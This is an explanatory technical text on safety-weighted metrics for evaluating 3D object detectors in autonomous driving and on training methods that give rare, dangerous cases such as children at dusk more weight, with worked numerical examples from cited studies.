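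A detector with an average precision (AP) of 0.69 gets the same score whether the pedestrian it missed was a child stepping off the kerb or someone walking away on the far pavement. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

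Much of the research on safety scores uses nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore with its own scoring rules, which *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes. A detected box matches an object of the same class if their centres lie close enough together on the ground, and AP is the average over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP. The other half goes to five measures of how well the matched boxes fit the objects in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting:

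$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{\text{5 errors}} \bigl(1 - \min(1, \text{error})\bigr)\right]$$

NDS takes into account how accurately a detector estimates an object's speed, but an error about a car driving away counts as much as one about a car approaching. The benchmark also leaves out labelled objects that neither lidar nor radar picked up. Missing a child at dusk who appears only in the camera image therefore doesn't lower the detector's score.

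### Covering the whole child

The overlap score counts errors the same on every side of a box. Suppose the child is 50 cm wide and 120 cm tall as seen from the vehicle, and two detectors each report a box. One box is too narrow and misses 10 cm of the child on the side nearest the vehicle's path. The other is too large and extends 15 cm beyond the child on each side and 40 cm above the head.

| Box | Size | Overlap score | Share of the child covered |
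|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 × 120 cm | 0.80 | 80% |
| Large | 80 × 160 cm | 0.47 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the narrow box counts as a detection and the large one as a miss plus a false alarm. But a vehicle that steers around the narrow box passes 10 cm closer to the child than planned, while the large box only makes the vehicle keep more distance than necessary.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, turn this observation into a requirement they call uncompromising spatial constraints, under which the predicted box must cover the whole object as seen from the vehicle. In the camera view, the predicted box must contain the true one. In the view from above, the predicted box's nearest point must be no farther from the vehicle than the true box's, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross. The view from above is necessary because a large enough box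 can contain the child in the camera view even if it is too far away.

For comparing detectors, they also define a graded version:

$$\text{USC} = \frac{\text{Area}(P \cap G)}{\text{Area}(G)} \times \left(\prod_{i} \frac{d_G^i}{\max(d_P^i, d_G^i)}\right)^{1/3}$$

The first factor is the share of the true box $G$ that the predicted box $P$ covers in the camera view. The second compares the distances $d$ from the vehicle to the nearest, leftmost and rightmost points of the two boxes, and it penalises errors only lightly. If the child stands 20 metres away and the detector places all three points at 21 metres, the score drops only to 0.95, although the predicted box fails the requirement.

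The graded score has two gaps. It applies only to objects the detector found, so a completely missed child doesn't lower it. A box as wide as the street would also score 1, provided it started close enough to the vehicle. Liao and colleagues therefore average the score over objects and classes and then take the mean of the result and NDS, which does penalise misses and bad fits. They call the combination NDS-USC. (Developers can also enlarge boxes after detection; see "Compensating for network errors elsewhere in the vehicle".)

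Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, later applied these scores to nine detectors. PGD, which uses cameras, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, did well on the standard scores but less well on coverage. The 2026 paper also tests a modified overlap score from the team's earlier work, ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), which developers can use in training. It gives each point of the true box a weight of

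$$\omega = \left(\frac{\text{distance to the centre of the box}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with both distances measured from the vehicle, so that covering the near side earns more than covering the far side. For a car 4 metres long whose centre is 10 metres ahead, and with α = 2, the near end counts 2.25 times as much as the far end. For a child 50 cm deep at 20 metres, the difference is only 5%. The weighting therefore does a lot for long vehicles close by and very little for pedestrians at the distance where the vehicle still has time to stop.

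As a training loss, EC-IoU brought small gains (for other safety-weighted losses, see "Training a network to respect the priority of hazards"). Six extra rounds of training with it raised PGD's NDS-USC to 65.36, compared with 64.19 for the ordinary loss, and mAP improved too. The largest effect was in SparseDrive, an end-to-end model (one network trained to go from sensor data to a driving path). The collision rate of its planned paths, averaged over ten training runs, fell by nearly 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%, while NDS dropped by about one point. The researchers checked the planned paths against recorded traffic, where nobody reacts to the vehicle, rather than in a closed-loop test, where the vehicle's own actions change what it perceives next. If the rate refers to the 6,019 labelled frames of the nuScenes validation set, the improvement is about two fewer collisions per run.

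At an intersection near Munich, adding roadside lidar to the vehicle's own raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 when boxes were matched by ordinary overlap. When Liao and colleagues matched them by EC-IoU, mAP rose only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the vehicle, which removed nearly all of its advantage under EC-IoU.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) tested a related score in closed loop. Its planning-aware AP leaves out hidden objects and rejects a match if the box puts the object's nearest surface more than 0.5 metres too far away. In the test, a planner drove in the nuPlan simulator using true boxes shifted by 0.6 metres rather than the output of real detectors.

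| Shift of the boxes | Ordinary mAP | Planning-aware mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, ordinary mAP is the same for both directions of shift, although only the shift away from the vehicle made the driving worse. Planning-aware mAP captures that difference, but it drops just as sharply for distant objects, where the same shift hardly affected the driving. Tanaka and colleagues write that their score represents this weaker effect well, but the figures in the last row contradict this.

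The same experiments show that mAP does not measure delay. With half a second of delay, mAP remained at 100 while the driving score fell to 0.898. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time.

### Comparing the planned paths

A different approach leaves it to the planner to determine which errors matter. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planner gives a probability for each position $x$ the vehicle might occupy at each future time $t$. Their score, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

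$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x \mid \text{true}) \, \log \frac{p_t(x \mid \text{true})}{p_t(x \mid \text{detected})}$$

If an error doesn't change the plan, PKL is zero. Distant objects therefore count for less without anyone choosing weights. In scenes selected because PKL and standard scores disagreed, people sided with PKL 79% of the time. This suggests that PKL matches intuition, though people looking at a scene may misjudge what would cause a crash.

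PKL can only be as reliable as its planner. If the planner gives too little weight to a child at the kerb, missing the child barely affects the score. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes a case of this kind, in which the vehicle was turning right at an intersection while two cars passed in front of it. Deleting one detector's correct report of the nearest car improved that detector's PKL from 3.67 to 3.31. Another detector reported two nonexistent objects almost directly in front of the vehicle and still got a nearly perfect 0.68.

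The researchers compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which weights each object by its distance, whether its path crosses the vehicle's, and the time to collision. In the right-turn scene, the two scores ranked the detectors in opposite order. Their correlation over 894 scenes was only 0.21, but it rose to almost 0.6 when the researchers removed correct detections from scenes with at most four cars. PKL reacted more to false alarms, and the criticality model more to misses. The study didn't measure collisions, so it can't show which score better reflects danger.

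### Time to collision and severity

Several scores, including the Object Criticality Model, calculate danger directly from distances and speeds, without a planner. For another of these scores, Volk and colleagues look ahead for 1.1 times the time the vehicle needs to stop. At 50 km/h, that is about 2.5 seconds on a road that allows braking at 6 m/s² and 7.6 seconds on a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s². If an undetected object comes closer than the safe distance during that time, they multiply the frame's score by a factor that depends on the likely impact, from 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for a probable death.

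Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, revise this method. For a vehicle ahead, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(\text{TTC} - 2.5)}}$$

$C$ is close to 1 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and close to 0 at four seconds. A pedestrian within about 5 metres always gets a value of 1. Accident statistics supply a severity $I$, also between 0 and 1. The score for a frame is then

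$$S = 1 - \frac{16\,C_0 I_0 + 4\,C_1 I_1 + C_2 I_2 + \dots}{16\,C_0 + 4\,C_1 + C_2 + \dots}$$

where the worst miss comes first and counts sixteen times. In one simulated scene, the vehicle approaches an intersection without detecting a car from the left. As the gap closes, $S$ falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard combination of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

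The formulas work less well for the child. The severity model for pedestrians uses the vehicle's speed and the pedestrian's age. For an eight-year-old hit at 30 km/h, it gives a 17% probability of death or serious injury, which becomes a severity of 0.14. If the detector misses this child directly ahead and makes no other error, $S$ is 0.86. Gamerdinger and colleagues interpret a final score above 0.8 as "very good". The same miss with an 80-year-old would give 0.51, which is "bad" on their scale. A hazard analysis would give both collisions a high severity because either could be fatal.

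### How hard the vehicle would have to brake

Time to collision shows how soon a crash would happen, but not what it would take to avoid it. Kaul and colleagues therefore convert each error into braking or steering. For a missed object that moves at constant speed, the necessary braking is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v \, t)}$$

where $R$ is the distance, $\Delta v$ the closing speed and $t$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose a vehicle approaches a standing child at 36 km/h. If the network first reports the child at 30 metres, the vehicle has to brake at 1.9 m/s², which is comfortable. At 15 metres it needs 4.2 m/s², and at 8 metres 10 m/s², about the limit of what tyres can do. The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest such value during the whole miss, and Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical from 4 m/s². Because MDR follows an object from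 frame to frame, it is sensitive to the long runs of misses that make a crash possible.

For false alarms, False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average braking demand multiplied by its duration. In one scene, a false alarm lasting 12 seconds with a demand of 1.5 m/s² got an FSR of 17.5 m/s. Another lasted only 1.5 seconds but demanded 6.4 m/s², and its FSR was 9.5 m/s. The longer one disrupts the journey more, but the short, hard braking is more dangerous for the van following close behind, so FSR ranks the two errors in the wrong order for that hazard. FSR can also exceed any speed loss that could really occur. Its highest value is 200 m/s, because the recorded vehicle never brakes and the demand keeps adding up.

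A third score, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, measures how sharply the vehicle would have to steer to avoid an object. In one case, the detector missed a car for 38 frames. The error reached the maximum MDR of 10 m/s², but avoiding the car required a sideways acceleration of only 0.5 m/s², so a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three perception systems and two datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors stayed below the critical thresholds, but even the errors above them were mostly harmless. Among missed cars with a critical MDR on nuScenes, roughly 90% were not in the vehicle's path, and the typical one was more than 20 metres to the side. The filter that selects objects for scoring checks only whether a collision is physically possible and ignores lanes. A stricter filter kept 2% of the misses, but it assumes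 that everyone continues as before and could drop a child who is about to turn into the road. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding errors that deserve a closer look and say they can't replace closed-loop tests.

### Which scores predict collisions

Two studies compared detector scores with the number of collisions in closed-loop simulation. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. They tested all sixteen versions with the same planner on 36 city routes in the CARLA simulator. Liao and colleagues connected twelve detectors to an emergency braking function and ran each one 100 times in a simulated car park. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and collisions, where 1 is a perfect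 linear relationship.

| Score | Schreier and colleagues, city | Liao and colleagues, car park |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP with more weight on near objects | 0.955 | – |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | – |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.653 | – |
| Coverage from the vehicle's viewpoint | – | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.925 |

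In the city, the ordinary scores did better than those based on the planner. This counts against the idea that the planner is the best guide to which errors matter, though Schreier and colleagues tested simple distances between paths, not PKL. One likely reason for the result is that such a distance treats an unnecessary early stop like a dangerous late one. It is also averaged over the whole drive, whereas a collision depends on a few frames.

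Average precision (AP) with more weight on near objects predicted collisions in the city best, and it needs neither a planner nor a new definition of a good bounding box. But it predicted the overall driving score less well than plain AP, because it gives higher scores to cautious vehicles that complete less of the route.

The differences within each column are less certain than they look. With twelve detectors, a 95% interval around the 0.806 for NDS runs from about 0.43 to 0.94, so it includes the 0.925 for NDS-USC. The half-trained detectors in the city study probably raised all the correlations there by widening the range of detector quality. The correlation for average precision also differs more between the two studies than most correlations differ within either study, which suggests that the planner, the traffic and the definition of a match matter at least as much as the choice of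 score. The scores based on time to collision and evasive effort have not had a comparable test. Gamerdinger and colleagues used a simulated sensor on a dataset of virtual accidents, and Kaul and colleagues used recorded drives.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that a score can predict the number of crashes on a real road. Liao and colleagues (2026) use a correlation of 0.8, based on the car park results, to estimate that roadside sensors would reduce collisions at an intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year, though they acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. The same formula implies that if automated vehicles had already reduced collisions to 1.44 a year, the sensors would prevent all of the remaining ones, which seems highly implausible.

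The correlation shows only whether detectors with better scores crash less often across the simulator's mix of situations. If all sixteen detectors missed every child at dusk, and the routes included few such children, the correlation could still be 0.9.

### One total or a limit for each hazard

Most of these scores are reduced to one number. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, notes that ApolloScape, a car-detection competition, sets a separate threshold for each type of error, but it merges the types into a single score, NDS, instead. Volk and colleagues make a single value a key requirement for their safety score so that systems are easy to compare. A single number helps in choosing between detectors, but it can hide a loss on one hazard behind a gain on another.

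In the hypothetical test set of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector missed 30 of the 100 children at dusk. If retraining made it miss all 100, recall for pedestrians would fall by 0.7 percentage points, and AP by about as much. Because nuScenes averages over ten classes, mAP would fall by only 0.07 points. NDS would fall by half of that, and NDS-USC by half as much as NDS, or roughly 0.02 points. The coverage part of NDS-USC wouldn't change much, because a missed child has no box to measure. Training with EC-IoU improved PGD's NDS-USC by 1.17 points, about 60 times as much, so a detector could miss every child at dusk and still achieve the highest score yet on a metric designed for safety.

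Separate scores reveal such losses but often conflict. On nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues counted 454 critical false alarms and 919 critical misses of cars for BEVFusion. AB3DMOT, a lidar system, had 4,816 critical false alarms but only 696 critical misses. BEVFusion made a quarter as many critical errors in total, yet it is the worse choice for the hazard of not braking. Part of the difference may come from the confidence threshold, which was 0.1 for both systems even though their confidence scores are not comparable. Raising the threshold for AB3DMOT would remove false alarms and add misses, so the conflict would remain.

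Developers can deal with this by setting a limit for each hazard and using the total only to choose among detectors that meet all the limits. The limits have to come from derivations like those for the taxiway sign and the stopped car, because the safety scores don't include any. Liao and colleagues complained at the start of their 2022 paper that nobody knows what score is good enough for deployment, and they left that threshold to later work. A detector may also be unable to meet every limit at once. Generous boxes, for example, protect the child but cause more needless braking, just as a low confidence threshold does. If no setting meets all the limits, the developer needs a better network or help from another part of the vehicle.

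## Training a network to respect the priority of hazards

When a detector exceeds the limit for one hazard, developers usually try retraining it first. Standard training only lowers the average error, so researchers have tried to build hazard priorities into training by changing the data, the loss or the network.

### What the average loss leaves out

For $n$ training examples, standard training looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

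$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss on that one example. Sorting the examples into groups, such as children at dusk and parked vans at noon, gives the same number in another form, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $L_g$ its average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \, L_g(\theta)$$

Abrecht and colleagues compare this with risk in safety engineering, which they describe as the product of exposure and severity. For misses, the total risk over the same groups would be

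$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{g} \text{exposure}_g \times \text{miss rate}_g \times \text{severity}_g$$

The share $n_g/n$ corresponds to exposure if the developers collected their data in the proportions that occur on the road. The average loss does not account for severity, so developers have to add it, either by weighting the loss or by changing how often severe cases appear in the data.

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 pedestrians, and 100 of them are children at dusk. The detector misses 40 of these children and 4,960 of the other pedestrians, so its overall miss rate is 5%. If retraining eliminated all 40 misses among the children, the overall rate would fall only to 4.96%. Reducing the misses among the other pedestrians by 1% would lower the overall rate slightly more than that.

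The loss is a little more sensitive to rare failures than the miss rate is, because a bad error raises it more than a slight one. A common choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the score the network gives to the correct class. If every missed pedestrian scores 0.1 and every detected one 0.95, each miss has a loss of 2.3 and each detection a loss of 0.05. The children account for about 0.6% of the total loss. Multiplying their loss by 10 would raise that share to between 5% and 6%, and raising it to half would take a weight of about 170.

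ISO 26262 doesn't supply such weights. Its severity classes rank injuries, but an S3 injury is not defined as three times as bad as an S1 injury, so someone has to decide how many missed parked vans are as bad as one missed child.

### Shared weights and a shared threshold

Even with the right weights in the loss, the hazards remain connected through the network's parameters (also called its weights, though they are different from the weights in the loss). Each training step moves the parameters a short distance $\eta$ against the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. A step that follows only the gradient of group A changes the loss of group B by about

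$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results. A step that improves A also improves B if the dot product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative. The dot product is guaranteed to be zero only if the two groups depend on entirely different parameters.

This sharing can improve the detection of children at dusk as well as worsen it. A hundred images are far too few to teach a network what a person looks like, so it has to learn most of that from images of adults in daylight. But if retraining makes the network accept fainter outlines as people, it may also mistake more shadows for people.

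The confidence threshold connects the hazards again after training. The following hypothetical figures continue the earlier example of the test set with 10,000 pedestrians.

| Threshold | Missed children at dusk (of 100) | Other missed pedestrians (of 9,900) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 80 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 30 | 6,000 |

If the requirement allows at most 5 missed children, the developers have to choose a threshold of 0.1. They then get 30 times as many false alarms, including in scenes at noon where 0.5 might have been low enough.

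Setting separate thresholds for different hazards requires separate outputs, and common benchmarks give developers little reason to create them. *SemLT3D* (2026), a paper on detecting rare objects with cameras, points out that the usual nuScenes evaluation merges children, police officers, construction workers and strollers into one pedestrian class. A detector trained on the merged class has one pedestrian score for all of them.

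The best threshold also depends on the product, so two products that use the same trained network could need different thresholds. Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, regards misses as the critical error at automation level 3 and above. For emergency braking at level 2, Cheng considers false alarms more critical, because the driver is still in control and needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

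### Oversampling and reweighting

The simplest way to give a rare group more influence in training is to use its examples more often (oversampling) or give their loss more weight (reweighting). Using each example of a child at dusk ten times per pass through the data has, on average, the same effect as multiplying its loss by ten. Both methods are much older than today's detectors, and *LTDA-Drive* (2025) still lists them as the usual remedies for rare road users.

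The clearest measurements come from outside driving. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduces a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a network can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was 63.7%. Drawing equally often from every group raised it to 88.0% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 95.1%.

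On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the same method raised accuracy for the worst group from 47.8% to 83.3%. The network had to recognise blond hair, and few of the portraits showed blond men. But on MultiNLI, a language task, the method slightly lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that training overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

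Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a more basic limit of reweighting in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means minimising the average loss.) A network with more parameters than training examples can often fit every example with zero loss. Multiplying a zero loss by any weight still gives zero, so the weighted and unweighted losses then have the same minimum.

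Many different sets of parameters can reach that minimum, but the proof shows that, for linear models, the weights cannot lead training to a better one. Every training step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one combination of those inputs fits all the labels. The weights therefore change only the path training takes to that combination. Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, reweighting and a method that minimises the loss of the worst group all ended with the same parameters.

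The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks. Regularisation, which includes penalties that keep a network from memorising its training data, can change the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower performance on that data. Real detectors have a different structure, and the proof doesn't cover a detector that still misses labelled boxes in its own training images.

If the detector misses children in the training images, weighting those examples more heavily may help. If it misses children only in new images, extra weight probably does little, and developers need more varied examples or stronger regularisation.

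Studies on driving data report similar difficulties. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, reports that resampling and reweighting have had limited success with rare classes, often at the expense of common ones, because both methods are restricted to the original data. Resampling images of children, for example, repeats the same children without adding new ones.

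Developers can also generate the missing examples. *LTDA-Drive* proposes to do this with diffusion models, a type of image generator, guided by a language model. This can increase the number and variety of rare road users in the training data, but only within the range the generator can produce. A generator trained on few images of children at dusk may render them badly.

*M4World* (2026), which describes a model that generates driving scenes for simulation, reports this difficulty. Many rare objects appeared in fewer than five of the model's training clips, and training on general driving data did not guarantee that it could place them reliably. *M4World* therefore trains a separate version of the model for each rare object, using an equal mix of clips with the object and clips of ordinary driving, and a few hundred training steps were enough. This works in simulation because the user knows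 which object to draw and can pick the right version. A vehicle would have to run all the versions at once or decide which one applies before it has recognised the object.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Fixed weights require developers to guess how much emphasis each group needs. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

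Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, keeps a weight for each group during training and multiplies it at each step by a factor that grows with the group's current loss. If the factor is $e^{0.1 L}$ and two groups have losses that stay at 2 and 0.5 for 20 steps, the first group ends up with about 20 times the weight of the second. Once the first group's loss falls below the second's, weight starts to shift toward the second group.

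Without strong regularisation, this did not work reliably. The table gives accuracy on new images, in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard regularisation | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Worst-group loss, standard regularisation | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Average loss, strong regularisation | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
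| Worst-group loss, strong regularisation | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With standard regularisation, every network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. This left almost no error for the worst-group loss to reduce, yet the networks misclassified up to 59% of the new images in their worst group. Good performance on a hazard in the training data is therefore no evidence that the network will handle that hazard on the road.

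Strong regularisation prevented the networks from fitting every training image. Networks trained on the average loss lost accuracy mostly in the rare groups, where errors raised that loss least. Networks trained on the worst-group loss stayed accurate on those groups, including on new images. Stopping training early had much the same effect as strong regularisation.

Sagawa and colleagues also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. The term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

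Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO and several newer methods with much less data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their training sets contained 800 images, with only 8 in the smallest group. On the simplest set, which showed small squares on light or dark backgrounds, ordinary training reached 100% accuracy for every group during training but 1.8% for the worst group afterwards. This confirms the 2019 finding in an extreme form. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 50.3% on this set, but lowered it from 7.3% to 4.8% on one set of smiling and unsmiling faces.

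Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation alters each training image just enough to change the network's answer, and then a person or a reliable model judges whether the answer should have changed. If not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, a pedestrian detector might miss a child after only the background was darkened. The method did best overall, with the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. But on one set of tissue images it lowered accuracy for the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. All the tests had only two classes and none involved driving, so they don't show which method would suit a detector.

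These methods also require group labels. Group DRO needs one for every training example, and developers need them in the validation data, which is set aside for choosing among trained networks. In most of Delzer and Bender's sets, a group had just two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They also tried a tool that finds groups automatically, but in one case only 20% of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there.

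The difficulty grows when several conditions matter together. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that each additional condition makes the groups even smaller. For example, if 10 of 100 children pictured at dusk are in the rain, and parked cars partly hide one in five of those 10, only two examples combine all three conditions.

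Training methods that assume complete knowledge of the groups can fail on groups that were left out, according to *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), although Sagawa and colleagues found signs that group DRO tolerates imperfectly specified groups. The 2026 paper proposes a way to adapt a network without group labels and reports better worst-group accuracy even when the developers know none of the groups.

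*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) is an older attempt to do without most group labels. It trains one network briefly, collects the examples that network gets wrong and gives them more weight in training a second network. Over four image and language tasks, accuracy on the worst group rose by 16.2 percentage points on average, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method still needs group labels for the validation data. It also emphasises whatever the first network got wrong, which in a driving dataset would include wrongly drawn boxes and harmless distant objects.

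Even with perfect group labels, Group DRO would not account for the severity of hazards. It minimizes the largest group loss, so it treats a loss of 0.5 on traffic cones as just as urgent as a loss of 0.5 on children. Delzer and Bender likewise considered no group more important than another. A developer could account for severity by multiplying each group's loss by a severity factor before taking the maximum. But a group that is nearly impossible to detect, such as pedestrians with only a hand visible behind a van, could then dominate the training without ever meeting its limit.

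### Weighting each pedestrian by danger

Danger also differs within a group, since only some pedestrians are in the vehicle's way. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024), led by researchers at Bosch, gives each pedestrian in the training images a separate criticality $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Like the safety scores for testing, $\kappa$ depends on distance and time to collision, but it also affects what the network learns.

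To find the time to collision, they calculate the area the vehicle could reach and the area the pedestrian could reach, and take the first moment at which the two overlap. This is a worst case, since the pedestrian may well walk elsewhere. Distance and time then give two values, each falling along a curve from 1 to 0 at a chosen limit:

$$\kappa_d = 1 - \left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^2 \qquad \kappa_c = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{TTC}}{\text{TTC}_{\max}}\right)^2 \qquad \kappa = \frac{2\kappa_c + \kappa_d}{3}$$

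If the limits were 40 metres and 4 seconds, a child 20 metres and 2 seconds away would get 0.75 for both and therefore a criticality of 0.75.

The criticality then changes the focal loss, a standard loss for detectors that gives less weight to examples the network already handles well:

$$FL_\kappa = -\alpha \, (1-p)^{\gamma - \kappa} \log p$$

Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives the ordinary focal loss, and $\gamma$ is normally 2. For a pedestrian of the highest criticality, the exponent falls from 2 to 1, which multiplies the loss by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the score.

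| Score of the pedestrian | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

The factor is smallest for pedestrians the network has almost completely missed. Their loss is already high, but criticality adds only 11% to it at a score of 0.1. By comparison, the 100 children in the earlier example would need a weight of about 170 to count as much as everyone else.

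Lyssenko and colleagues trained two camera detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on nuScenes and counted pedestrians as critical if they were within 20 metres and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation set, about 2%, met both conditions. RetinaNet found 88.1% of them with the ordinary focal loss and 90.6% with the adapted version. For FCOS, the share rose from 91.8% to 95.0%.

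Those gains correspond to four more pedestrians detected by RetinaNet and five more by FCOS. With so few cases, the sampling error of each percentage is about two points, so the improvement may be partly chance. The share of non-critical pedestrians detected fell by less than one percentage point for both detectors. Precision fell slightly for RetinaNet and rose slightly for FCOS. After the training, RetinaNet still missed 15 critical pedestrians and FCOS missed 8.

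Reducing $\gamma$ to 1 for every pedestrian helped RetinaNet slightly less than the adapted loss did, and it lowered the share of critical pedestrians that FCOS found from 91.8% to 83.0%. Using distance alone worked as well as using the full criticality in the critical zone for both detectors, but it produced more false alarms. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without calculating any pedestrian's reachable area.

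The adapted loss doesn't distinguish dangerous false alarms from harmless ones. Lyssenko and colleagues could calculate the criticality of a labelled pedestrian from the recorded position and speed, but there is no such record for a pedestrian who doesn't exist. They leave the treatment of false alarms to later work. Until then, the loss covers only the hazard of not braking, and developers have to check separately that needless braking hasn't increased.

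### A separate output for the area ahead

All these methods train a single set of parameters for all situations. Cheng's 2020 design separates part of the network, starting from PIXOR, a lidar detector that divides the ground into small squares and predicts for each one whether a car is nearby and where its box lies. The first part of PIXOR, the backbone, extracts features from the sensor data, and a smaller part, the head, turns them into boxes.

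Cheng defines a critical area close to the vehicle, where a missed or badly placed box could quickly lead to a collision. In the experiments it reaches 30 metres ahead and 15 metres to each side. Cheng then builds the new detector as follows:

1. Train an ordinary PIXOR network, then freeze the backbone so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Attach two copies of the head. One keeps its old parameters and covers everything outside the critical area.
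3. Train the other copy further, using only the squares in the critical area and a loss with a tolerance.
4. Merge overlapping boxes in the critical area more cautiously than usual.

For a square with a car, the tolerance-based loss is, in simplified notation,

$$\ell = \max(0,\, \alpha - p) + \sum_{k} \max\bigl(0,\, |\text{output}_k - \text{label}_k| - \delta_k\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the confidence threshold and $\delta_k$ the permitted error in each number that describes the box. A car with a score of 0.35 and a well-placed box adds 0.15 to the loss at a threshold of 0.5. At a score of 0.51 it adds nothing. A standard loss practically never reaches zero, because that would require perfect boxes, whereas this one reaches zero as soon as every box is good enough.

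A loss of zero therefore means that the network reports every training car in the critical area and that no box is off by more than the tolerance. Cheng proves how far the software must enlarge each box so that it contains the whole labelled car. If the centre may be off by 0.3 metres in one direction and 0.4 in the other, the position error alone requires a margin of 0.5 metres, and errors in size and angle add to that.

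PIXOR often predicts several boxes for the same car. The usual merging step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the rest, which could undo the guarantee by deleting the only box that covered the car. Cheng's alternative, non-max-inclusion, draws a new box around all of them. In a first trial on the KITTI benchmark, this could make a box 60% wider and 30% longer. A car 1.8 metres wide would then appear 2.9 metres wide on the vehicle's map, and a row of parked cars could seem to block a narrow street.

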